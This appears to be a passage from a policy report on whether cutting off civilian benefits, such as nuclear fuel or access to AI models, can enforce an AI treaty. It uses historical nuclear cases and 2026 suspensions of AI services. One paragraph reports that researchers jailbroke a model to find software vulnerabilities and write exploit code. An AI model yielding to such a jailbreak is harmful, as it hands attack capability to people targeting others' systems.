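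The United States took years to stop supplying nuclear fuel to India. In September 1976, more than two years after India's nuclear test, the two countries were still agreeing a delivery schedule. A shipment of 7.6 tonnes due in September 1977 was delayed while Congress debated a non-proliferation bill, according to a statement to the Parliament of India (1978). President Carter visited India in January 1978 and promised that the fuel would be delivered.

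Two months later, Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. It barred civil nuclear exports to states outside the five recognised nuclear powers unless they accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those they had built themselves. India refused. Rao told Parliament that deliveries had been fairly regular until early 1978 but had been subject to long delays since (Parliament of India, 1980).

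Even then the cut-off was incomplete. In 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to license more fuel for Tarapur. Carter, who wanted India's goodwill after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, overruled the commission, and the Senate voted 48 to 46 to let the shipments go ahead. An Indian official in 1973 would have had good reason to think that a test was unlikely to end Tarapur's fuel supply.

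India also had leverage because Tarapur's spent fuel contained plutonium. Indian officials argued that if the United States broke its promise to supply the station, India's promises about the spent fuel would lapse too. In July 1982 the United States itself suggested that France take over the supply (Parliament of India, 1982), and French fuel arrived in May 1983.

| What India had received | What the supplier stopped | What happened next |
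|---|---|---|
| CIRUS | Canadian cooperation, from 1974 | The reactor ran until 2010 |
| CANDU designs and training | Further Canadian help | India built more reactors of the same type |
| Fuel for Tarapur | American shipments | France took over in 1983 |
| Spare parts for Tarapur | American parts | Output fell by about a quarter |

French fuel was a close substitute for American fuel, so the fallback in the compliance condition was worth almost as much as the service. The fuel cut-off therefore did India little harm once France had stepped in. The loss of spare parts did more damage. Business India (1993) attributed a fall in each reactor's capacity, from 210 to 160 megawatts, to an American embargo on spares. Parts for an early General Electric reactor were presumably harder to find than fuel, which several countries could make.

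The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export conditions, began to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities in 1992, fourteen years after the US Congress did. Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) reported that France would stop supplying Tarapur, and that some Indian officials saw this as a ploy to make India sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India did not sign, and it bought fuel from China, which was then outside the group, in the mid-1990s and from Russia, a member, in 2001.

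India never accepted safeguards on all its facilities, and it tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. By 2005 the United States wanted India as a partner to balance China. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, a December 2006 law allowed the president to waive several of the usual requirements for India. Nuclear trade could resume two years later, after an exclusion of about thirty years during which India kept its weapons.

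This is weak evidence about whether the threat of losing fuel can deter a test, because Congress passed the law four years after the test. It is better evidence about what a late cut-off can achieve against a state that has another supplier. The episode may also have frightened governments that intended to comply. India had kept Tarapur's fuel under safeguards, but it lost the supply over plutonium from a different reactor, under a law passed fifteen years after the contract. Such fears are one reason for the later idea of an international fuel bank.

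### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan both worked towards nuclear weapons in the 1970s and backed down under American pressure. France had agreed to sell South Korea a reprocessing plant. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger both the wider relationship and help with South Korea's power reactors, and South Korea gave up the plant in early 1976. Taiwan promised the same year not to reprocess spent fuel, but in 1988 the United States had to press it again, this time to close a research reactor that Canada had supplied.

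*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) counts both among five cases in the 1970s in which the United States opposed the sale of reprocessing or enrichment technology. In each case the United States at least partly succeeded, either by blocking the sale or by securing tighter safeguards. The other three were Brazil, Iran and Pakistan, so the pressure also worked on countries that were not close allies. Pakistan still built nuclear weapons by another route.

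Neither South Korea nor Taiwan had a nuclear power station connected to its grid in 1976, so there was no fuel supply to interrupt. The United States was threatening the reactors they were planning or building. Those reactors mattered to both governments because they imported nearly all their oil and had just been through the price rises of 1973. But the United States also had troops in South Korea and defence treaties with both governments. A government that fears invasion will probably worry more about losing American protection than about a delayed power station.

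India had no American guarantee to lose, and it did not back down. This fits the view that South Korea and Taiwan backed down mainly because their guarantees were at risk, but it doesn't establish it. India had already tested a device when the pressure came, while South Korea and Taiwan were still far from one. India also found another supplier, whereas the United States obstructed South Korea's purchase of the French plant. The three cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of cutting off civilian supply. An AI treaty that threatened only model access would rely on the equivalent of a civilian supply cut-off, the part of the threat whose effect on South Korea and Taiwan is least clear.

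### Bushehr and the return of spent fuel

Russia's arrangement with Iran tried to leave much less behind than Canada had left in India. Construction of a power station at Bushehr began in 1975 and stopped for years, until Russia took the project over in the 1990s. In February 2005 the two governments agreed that Russia would supply the fuel and take it back after use. It works in four steps:

1. Russia makes fuel rods from uranium enriched to a few per cent, far below the roughly 90% that Fuhrmann gives for weapons, and ships them to Bushehr.
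2. The reactor uses each rod for several years. At each refuelling, the operators replace part of the core.
3. The spent rods, which now contain plutonium, cool in a pool at the station for some years.
4. Russia takes them back, so that Iran does not build up a permanent stock.

If Russia stopped supplying fuel, the station would run until its next refuelling, much as a chip would run until its licence expired. Iran would keep the building, its trained operators and any spent fuel still cooling in the pool. The spent fuel is the weak point, because Russia can withhold new fuel on its own but needs Iran's cooperation to collect the old. To extract the plutonium, however, Iran would need a reprocessing plant, and inspectors would have a good chance of noticing that fuel rods were missing.

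The training was harder to limit. According to Fuhrmann, American officials worried in the mid-1990s that contacts with Russian specialists would give Iran expertise it could use in a secret weapons programme.

The arrangement also left Iran's own enrichment plants untouched. Iran argued that it needed them because foreign suppliers might fail to deliver. Russia delayed the first fuel delivery in 2007, blaming late payments, which can only have strengthened that argument. Taking back the spent fuel kept a civilian benefit from becoming bomb material, but it could not give Iran sufficient reason to stop enriching uranium at its own plants.

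### Does civilian help lead to weapons?

Individual cases can mislead, so political scientists have also looked for patterns across all states. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that states that received civilian help, even training for scientists, were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they faced security threats.

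In his dissertation, Fuhrmann counted the agreements that had entitled each country to foreign nuclear technology, materials or knowledge up to each year. He then used a Cox model, a statistical method for studying how long it takes for something to happen, to estimate whether countries with more agreements tended to start weapons programmes earlier. The model accounted for wealth, industrial capacity, rivalries, alliances with nuclear powers, democracy and trade. He dropped a country from this part of the analysis once it had started a programme.

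Fuhrmann's count of civilian nuclear help never falls. He reasons that a country helped in 1970 still has that help in 1980, because technology, materials and knowledge "cannot be taken away once they are provided." That fits CIRUS and training, but Tarapur's reactors used up their fuel. Because the count treats irrevocable transfers and revocable services alike, his finding is a good reason to be careful with civilian help in general, but it is weak evidence about which form is safer.

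The count is also a crude measure of help, since it gives a contract to train a few scientists the same weight as one to build a power station. By 2000 Germany had signed 171 such agreements, Japan 122 and India 39. Neither Germany nor Japan is on either of the two lists of weapons programmes that Fuhrmann used. The model's other variables may explain some of these contrasts, but the count still doesn't measure what each country received.

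Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann's article in the same journal, under the title *Correspondence*, and he replied. Kroenig's research had traced weapons acquisition to a narrower cause, "sensitive" assistance such as the French help Israel received between 1958 and 1965. If a few transfers of that kind explained the whole pattern, ordinary training and research reactors would be less dangerous than Fuhrmann claims. Fuhrmann's dissertation had already tried to address this possibility by including sensitive assistance as a separate variable, and it reported robust support for his broader argument.

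It is harder to establish whether civilian nuclear help led states to seek weapons or whether the ambition came first. Fuhrmann's dissertation also found that states already pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive civilian technology. Removing states from the data once they start a weapons programme excludes the agreements they sign afterwards, but not those a government signs while it is still deciding whether to start one.

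Miller's 2017 article examined power stations instead of agreements and came to a more reassuring result. He identified 28 states that had a power reactor in operation or under construction at some time up to 2009 and never pursued nuclear weapons. Another 17 did pursue them between 1954 and 2009:

| Among the 17 states that pursued nuclear weapons | Number |
|---|---|
| Had a nuclear energy programme at some time during the pursuit | 10 |
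| Began the energy programme first | 5 |
| Already had a power reactor running when the pursuit began | 1 (Argentina) |

Miller also found that states with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely than other states to pursue nuclear weapons, or to acquire them once they had a weapons programme. With only 17 cases of pursuit, however, this comparison could easily miss a moderate effect.

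India's case suggests how Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right. India built its first nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor and the skills of people trained abroad. Fuhrmann's count is meant to include this kind of help, but Miller's measure leaves it out. Miller's measure does include Tarapur, which left India dependent on foreign fuel but did not supply the plutonium.

Miller suggests that energy programmes might restrain a government by making it dependent on foreign suppliers and its nuclear activities more visible. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for light-water reactors, the most common type, and eleven of those twelve belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Reactors, foreign contracts and safeguards also give intelligence agencies and inspectors more to watch. In the compliance condition, dependence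 increases what a state loses in a cut-off, and visibility increases the probability p that a breach leads to one.

But a government that wants to avoid both can do without an energy programme. North Korea began building a reactor suited to plutonium production in 1980. The United States noticed the reactor in 1982 but didn't understand its likely purpose until 1984. By the time the United States could organise international action in 1992, inspectors thought North Korea had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

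### Why threats deter more than they stop

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that some states never started nuclear programmes because they expected to be punished with sanctions. Sanctions look like a failure if one counts only the cases in which a government imposed them, because that count leaves out any states deterred by the threat.

Suppose five states would each gain 4 from a weapons programme, and would lose 1, 2, 5, 6 and 8 respectively from sanctions. If all five believe the threat of sanctions, the last three never start. The first two start, are sanctioned and carry on, because they still gain more than they lose. An observer who looks only at imposed sanctions would see them fail both times, although the threat stopped the other three states.

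Miller tested this on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, collected cases of American non-proliferation sanctions, and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. In his account, the threat of sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote sanctions into law and the United States began to use them regularly. States that depended more on the United States had more to lose. After the late 1970s, only "insulated, inward-looking regimes" pursued nuclear weapons, and sanctions rarely stopped those regimes.

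The start dates of weapons programmes fit the argument. Seven states started programmes between 1960 and 1979, and three (North Korea, Iraq and Iran) did so between 1980 and 2000, according to a list by Singh and Way that Fuhrmann reproduces. This doesn't show that sanctions caused the decline, because membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty grew over the same period and the Soviet Union used fuel supplies and safeguards to control its own clients' programmes. Miller's measure of dependence also combines economic and security ties, so a treaty designer can't tell from his result whether losing a civilian service alone would have been enough.

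A programme is also harder to stop once it is under way, because the government has already paid much of the cost. Suppose a weapon is worth 10 to a government and costs 6 to develop. At the start the government stands to gain 4, so a threatened loss of 5 deters it. Once it has spent 5, it can finish for 1 more and gain 9, so the same threat fails. The same applies to a forbidden AI training run, as in the earlier example of losing rented chips on day 90.

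Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, uses case studies of Taiwan and Pakistan to argue that a credible threat can stop even a programme already under way, if the state depends on the United States and started the programme because it underestimated the risk of sanctions. An AI treaty would do better to prevent that misunderstanding by stating the penalty before any member begins to cheat. States with their own chips and models would still be insulated from such threats, like the regimes Miller describes that do not depend on the United States.

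### How AI services differ from reactor fuel

A reactor uses up its fuel and needs new deliveries to keep running, but a recipient of AI services can keep a model's answers and distil them into its own model. Inspectors can also count fuel rods, and Russia can ask for the return of the rods it supplied. An AI provider can't collect the copies of a model's outputs or know how many exist.

The passage of time helps an AI provider more than it helped the United States at Tarapur. Twenty-year-old reactors needed the same type of fuel as when they were new, so France could replace the American supply completely. CIRUS could still make plutonium half a century after Canada built it. Copied models and chips become outdated much faster, so a substitute supplier has to keep improving what it offers to keep replacing the original provider.

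But the faster pace also shortens the time in which a cut-off can work. By Singh and Way's dating, India took ten years from the start of its weapons programme to its first test, while a forbidden training run might take 100 days. The United States took four years after India's test to pass the law that ended Tarapur's supply.

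## What happened when AI and cloud services were cut off

The law that ended Tarapur's fuel supply came four years after India's nuclear test, but a US government order in June 2026 shut down two AI models within hours. The order was an export-control measure, not a treaty penalty. The models' foreign users had made no promise about their own AI development, so the case can't show whether the threat of a cut-off deters anyone from breaking such a promise. It does show how a provider withdraws a widely used AI service, who is harmed, and how other governments respond.

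### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing software flaws.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) describes the order as a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before any foreign national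 could use the models and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that night.

Press accounts differ on how fully Lutnick explained the restrictions in the letter. A Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), said the government was concerned that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries might use the models. The Bloomberg report in News Times said that Lutnick cited laws about that kind of risk but gave no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts can be right if he named a legal category of risk without giving any facts. A week later, four members of the House of Representatives asked him for the facts in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Representative Liccardo's office. They also asked what would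 have to change for him to lift the order, and who would decide.

Anthropic believed the order was a response to a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get round its safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence, that the jailbreak was narrow, and that recalling models for such flaws would stop nearly all new releases. It later tested other models on the same tasks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a stake in the results. If the results are right, the order denied a foreign intelligence service little that it couldn't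 get elsewhere.

Another reason may have been officials' fear that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report of this fear, but the report rested on a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue.

The government then eased the restrictions in stages:

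| Date in 2026 | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | A small number of cyber-defence partners |
| 12 June, evening | None | None |
| 26 June | None | More than 100 US institutions may have it |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | A set of US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

The exemption of 26 June also covered the approved institutions' foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). A French engineer at an approved American bank could therefore use Mythos 5, while a French bank could not. On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models.

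In return, according to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if the company fell short. These conditions all applied to the provider, so a foreign customer could do nothing to regain access. A treaty penalty, by contrast, is supposed to give the recipient a reason to change its conduct.

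### How the shutdown worked

Tan described missing legal powers as one difficulty in stopping the use of rented chips, and export-control specialists had similar doubts about the legal basis for the June order. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that export law assumes an item moves from one country to another, while the weights of a model like Fable 5 stay on American servers and people abroad use it remotely. The order relied partly on the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States as exporting it. These doubts did not delay the cut-off, because Anthropic complied first and argued afterwards. A company facing criminal penalties at home will probably do the same next time, but an Indonesian data centre under contract to a Chinese customer might not.

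Anthropic cut off Americans too because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, points out that the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, all using a shared cloud service. A location check would have missed a foreign national in Chicago. Many people also use a model indirectly, through office software or automated agents that send requests to it, and a legal note in the National Law Review warned companies that the order could cover those uses.

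A treaty provider could cut off a government more easily if it supplied each government through separate accounts, because it could close one government's accounts and leave the rest open. But if the benefit were access for all of a country's companies and citizens, the provider would again have to decide who counted as belonging to that country. Some of them could also keep sending requests after the cut-off through a branch office abroad or a reseller.

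Customers had a good immediate fallback, because all of Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, as did its competitors' existing models. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have rebuilt their work around it. For nineteen days, customers lost whatever advantage it had over Opus 4.8. If a breach gains a government 4 units, as in the earlier example, and has a 50% chance of triggering a cut-off, a nineteen-day suspension would deter it only if the service beat the fallback by about 154 units a year, ignoring discounting. Customers did not know on 12 June that access would return so soon, but a government considering a future breach can now draw on this example.

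Mythos users probably lost more. Before the order, Anthropic had let organisations in more than 15 countries use Mythos to scan their systems for flaws, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. These organisations included power, water and healthcare bodies. They kept part of the benefit, because the flaws they had already repaired stayed repaired. But they could no longer use Mythos to check new code, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described allies' cyber capabilities as stunted by the loss.

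The cut-off also harmed Americans. Customers in the United States lost both models, although the government had no objection to their using them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, publicly asked the government to relent. Anthropic, which had recently filed to go public, had to withdraw its best product in launch week. To restore it, the company promised the government early access to future models, staff for joint research and a large allocation of computing power. Fable 5 was also slightly worse for ordinary users when it returned. Its new safety filter blocked the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and those requests then went to Opus 4.8.

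Domestic users gave the government a reason to restore access quickly. A treaty provider would face less of this pressure if it could cut off one recipient alone, so its threat to keep the service off for years would be easier to believe.

### What other governments asked for

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in France three days after the order. European leaders mostly asked for more access to American models. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that it was in both sides' interest for Europeans to use the best ones, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted the technology to be available to all countries, and added that Europe had to catch up. The EU had a particular grievance because Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June,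 after weeks of negotiation, and the order took that access away within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

The leaders discussed a scheme under which "trusted partners", either countries or companies, could use advanced American models despite the restrictions. The stated benefit was better cyber-defence against rivals such as China. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a broader US-led coalition to set rules for AI, but *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reported no binding outcome. The White House later ran a trusted-partner programme that gave selected companies models before their public release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that outsiders understood little about it.

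A treaty could offer its members the same kind of exclusive access, and the G7's interest is some evidence that governments value it. But Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reported a warning from the French president, Emmanuel Macron, that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. He was arguing for wider access, so he had a reason to exaggerate the harm of refusing it.

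Others concluded that Europe needs its own models. Arthur Mensch, co-founder of the French developer Mistral, argued in *Le Monde* that the owner of a closed model can raise its price, retire it or cut off access without the user having any say, and gave the June suspension as an example. Mistral sells the alternative he recommends. CCIA Europe, a trade body made up mainly of American companies, has an interest on the other side. ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* cites research for CCIA Europe that put the cost of European AI independence at €115 billion over ten years. The EU's own upper estimate was €18 billion.

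India, a guest at the summit, brought the founder of Sarvam AI, which builds models for Indian languages. The Indian case for domestic models is similar to Mensch's, with the added concern that foreign developers may neglect those languages. India's policy predates the June order, since the government chose Sarvam in 2025 to build a national model. The European Commission had also announced its plans for large AI computing centres before the order, so neither policy began as a reaction to the cut-off.

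On the last day of the summit, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join a global AI cooperation organisation. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this invitation, and China's cheap or free models, with the G7's talk of access for selected partners. China had proposed the organisation a year earlier, so this too was an existing plan that the American order made more attractive. If China offers model weights, a developing country will depend less on both China and the United States, but a Chinese API would only add a second supplier that could cut the country off.

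### Nayara, Cursor and the British testers

In July 2025, the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner about 49% owned by the Russian company Rosneft. Because of the sanctions, Microsoft, an American company, suspended its services to Nayara in India, where EU sanctions do not apply. Nayara's staff lost access to their email and Teams accounts, and the company complained that it could no longer reach its own data, even though it had paid for the licences. It turned to the Indian provider Rediff for email and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them.

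The suspension was brief, like the one in June 2026, but it did more harm per day because Nayara used these services for routine work and stored its records in them. Holding a customer's data makes a cut-off more harmful, but it's a poor model for a treaty because a government that feared losing its tax records would not store them with the provider, and would then depend less on the service.

OpenAI gave much more warning to Cursor, whose programming tool lets users choose among several developers' models. On 28 August 2026, after SpaceX had bought Cursor, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. That gave Cursor eleven weeks to move its users to other models. SpaceX also develops the Grok models, so this was a commercial decision about a competitor.

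Long notice protects people who rely on a service, but it would also protect a violator. A government with eleven weeks' notice could collect outputs for distillation or complete most of a 100-day training run on rented chips. A treaty could reduce this problem by giving hospitals long notice while closing large computing accounts immediately.

The United States also tried to delay access that was meant for checking models. In September 2026, the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute could test them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By 11 October, it had dropped its request that the developers withhold the models (*US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, a Telegraph report carried by The Business Times). Britain is a close ally with some of the most experienced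 testers, yet it still depended on American permission. An inspectorate under an AI treaty would be in the same position if it could access models only with the provider's consent.

| Case | Who made the decision | Warning to users | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The US government | None | Fable 5 back after nineteen days |
| Nayara | Microsoft, because of EU sanctions | None, according to Nayara | Services back after about a week |
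| Cursor | OpenAI | Eleven weeks | OpenAI intended a permanent end |
| British testers | The White House, by request | Not reported | Request reportedly dropped within weeks |

None of the users had broken a promise to the provider about their own conduct. In the three cases that governments triggered, access returned or the request lapsed quickly. These cases are too few and too varied to predict how long a treaty cut-off would last, but they give a recipient little reason to expect a long one.

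### How control of a hub becomes power

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain why a government can do this. Over time, most of the traffic in a global network tends to pass through a few hubs. Banks, for example, want to join the payment system that other banks already use, so a system that gets ahead tends to keep growing. Companies built most of these hubs for efficiency, but a government with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or to shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). The government also needs laws and agencies able to give the orders, so two states with equally important companies may have unequal power.

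Their main financial example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to get paid for its oil.

The June order fits this account well because Anthropic's models ran on servers that the US government could reach through a single American company. The agreement that ended the suspension added the second kind of power, access to information, because Anthropic promised to report malicious activity to the government. The company had already begun keeping customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. A foreign ministry using such a service has to consider both whether the provider's government might cut off access and what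 that government might learn.

Switching to another American developer would not have solved the problem either. On the day the government partly released Mythos 5, OpenAI gave its new GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the same government had approved. Counting companies therefore overstates how many independent suppliers a recipient has, and the relevant number for a treaty is how many governments could each stop the supply.

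Farrell and Newman expect states to look for ways round a hub once someone has used it against them. In finance, they have been slow to find them. Russia began building its own messaging system in 2014 after threats to disconnect it from SWIFT, and China opened a payment system for its currency in 2015. France, Germany and Britain created a channel called INSTEX in 2019 so that European companies could trade with Iran despite American sanctions. It completed one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023. European governments wanted an alternative and had the money to build one, but companies would not risk their American business to use it.

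An AI user can switch providers more easily than a bank can leave SWIFT. A bank that moves to a new payment system needs other banks to move too, whereas a hospital can change its AI model on its own. AI stays concentrated mostly because of the cost of chips and training and the resulting gap in quality. While open and foreign models lag far behind, users may complain about a cut-off but stay, as SWIFT's users did. They could leave quickly once the gap is small.

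### Did users move away?

The earliest signs that customers might switch providers came from companies hoping to profit from it. Within days of the order, the Canadian developer Cohere said it had received a "huge number" of enquiries from businesses and a large number from governments, according to BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*. An enquiry doesn't commit a customer to switching, and Cohere did not say how many became contracts. Access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later, which would have made switching much less urgent.

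Nick Patience, an industry analyst, wrote in *Patience on AI* on 21 October that Anthropic's revenue was still growing fast, though more slowly than before (Patience, 2026). Patience did not attribute the slowdown to the June suspension, and fast-growing companies usually slow down as they get larger. The continued growth makes a mass departure of customers unlikely.

Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, moved work to an open model. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Harvey had kept about 50 cents of each dollar of revenue after direct costs, but that the price of AI models turned this into a loss of 50 cents by June. Harvey became profitable on this measure again after building its own model on China's Kimi K3, according to the same article. Cost alone could explain the move, without any fear of a cut-off. Because such moves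 were already under way, a rise in the use of open models after June would not by itself show that the order had caused it.

A better test would compare customers the order affected with similar ones it didn't, but this is difficult because the suspension affected Americans and foreigners alike. Foreign customers had more reason to fear a second order, so one could still check whether they moved more of their spending away from American developers over the following year than American customers did. Public evidence up to December 2026, mainly announcements, enquiries and company totals, did not settle this.

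Even that comparison could miss the most important change, which is that customers may stay but arrange a backup. Suppose a hospital network would lose 100 if its AI service stopped for a month, but only 20 if it kept a second model ready at a cost of 4 a year. If the network sees a 2% yearly chance of a stoppage, the second model saves it 1.6 a year on average, so it doesn't buy one. If a cut-off elsewhere raises its estimate to 10%, the second model saves 8 a year and is worth buying. The network keeps using and paying for the first service, so no customer seems to have left. But it would now lose 20 instead of 100 in a month-long cut-off, so the provider has lost most of its leverage.

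*Patience* argues that open models can limit what the leading developers charge without winning many of their customers. They can limit a treaty penalty in the same way.

A treaty would cause more or less of this hedging depending on why recipients think they might lose access. A recipient that intends to comply and expects to be cut off only after a proven breach has little reason to pay for a backup. The June order gave foreign users a reason to pay for one no matter how well they behaved.

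## Rules that make withdrawal credible and protect recipients

The members of an AI treaty have to convince a recipient that a breach will end its access and that nothing else will. A government that fears losing access even if it complies will pay for a substitute, which weakens the penalty for a breach. The hospital network that kept a second model ready cut its loss from a stoppage by four-fifths. If a government does the same, the yearly advantage of the service over its fallback drops from 2 to 0.4. With the earlier figures (a 50% chance of a permanent cut-off and a discount factor of 0.9), its expected loss from a breach then falls from 9 to 1.8. A breach that gains 4 becomes worthwhile, even if the government did not intend to break the treaty when it built the substitute.

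### The coercion objection

Dennis and colleagues describe two ways a leading AI state could use benefits to coerce others. It could restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise spread through the market, then ease the restriction for governments that accept its terms. Or it could offer generous access, wait until the recipient's economy and public services depend on it, then threaten to withdraw that access unless the recipient adopts some policy.

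American analysts have discussed the first method openly. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) considers limiting chip exports to every country and relaxing the limits in return for concessions, such as lower tariffs, higher military spending or looser regulation of American technology companies. It warns against relying on such deals everywhere, but suggests that Washington could press India to lower trade barriers and switch from Russian to American oil and gas, neither of which concerns AI safety.

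The objection is hard to answer because the dependence that deters a breach also makes coercion possible. If a service is worth 2 a year more than the fallback, losing it for good leaves the recipient 18 worse off. The recipient would therefore do better to accept any demand that leaves it less than 18 worse off. For a secret training run, the expected loss from the same threat is only 9, because there is only a 50% chance that the breach leads to a cut-off. A provider making a political demand, by contrast, always knows whether the recipient has refused. So a benefit large enough to deter breaches that inspectors might miss gives the provider more than enough power to extract other concessions.

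Dennis and colleagues add that even safety rules made in good faith can entrench an unequal order. They compare such rules with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Non-nuclear states accepted its restrictions for everyone's security but increasingly resent them. Shared computing power might also come with outside monitoring, which would limit how freely a recipient could use it.

The recipient may not get what it was promised. Only a handful of rich countries have met the long-standing UN target of spending 0.7% of national income on aid. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) describe a similar record in global health, where poorer countries supply genetic material for research but usually don't get a fair share of the resulting products. They suspect that "sharing" AI may in practice mean dependency.

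After the June 2026 suspension, Indian executives made the same complaint from experience. Some Indian companies and government agencies had received early access to Mythos that month and were testing it for cybersecurity, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate*. Pratyush Kumar, the head of Sarvam AI, wrote that anyone whose main technological advantage is controlled by outsiders has to accept being vulnerable. Ashish Tandon, who runs the security company Indusface, said the order had ended the assumption that the best technology "stays available to anyone who licenses it", as quoted in Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*. The investor Mohandas Pai called for a fund of 500 billion rupees a year for AI and other advanced technology, according to ABP Live's *India Just Lost Access To Anthropic's Fable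 And Mythos*. Several of them would profit from more Indian spending on technology, but their argument doesn't depend on that.

One reply is that most countries will depend on foreign AI with or without a treaty. Paras Chopra, who founded the Indian research lab Lossfunk, told his followers that building a model like Fable was a matter of computing power and funding, and India has far less of both than the leading American companies. The June order also affected customers who had no treaty, and a treaty that limited the grounds for a cut-off would be better than no protection. This reply answers the general fear of dependency well, but it doesn't help a country that would have kept foreign models out of its ministries if the treaty had not made them cheap.

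Another reply is to give recipients more benefits that they can keep. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution of AI's economic gains with technology transfer, training and limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. Benefits that a recipient can keep make it harder to coerce, but they also leave it better off if it breaks the treaty. A treaty can avoid this by giving compliant recipients protections that a violator can't use, which requires a trustworthy way to tell compliant recipients from violators.

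### Deciding that a breach has occurred

The provider could decide for itself whether a recipient has broken the treaty. That would be quick, but the provider might gain from a guilty finding. A vote of all members would spread the power, though states would probably vote with their allies. Scholefield and colleagues propose an international network of AI safety institutes with authority to pause development when the risks are unacceptable. Such institutes have the technical knowledge to recognise a forbidden training run. But most are government bodies, so a panel drawn from them would need rules that exclude the institutes of the accusing and accused states.

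International trade has a working example of a panel that rules first and lets the injured party retaliate afterwards. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) describes a dispute over tariffs that the United States put on imported steel in 2002. The European Union (EU) complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and a panel and then an appeals body ruled against the United States. The rulings allowed the EU to impose its own tariffs, and it chose politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a closely contested state in American elections. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to start in December 2003.

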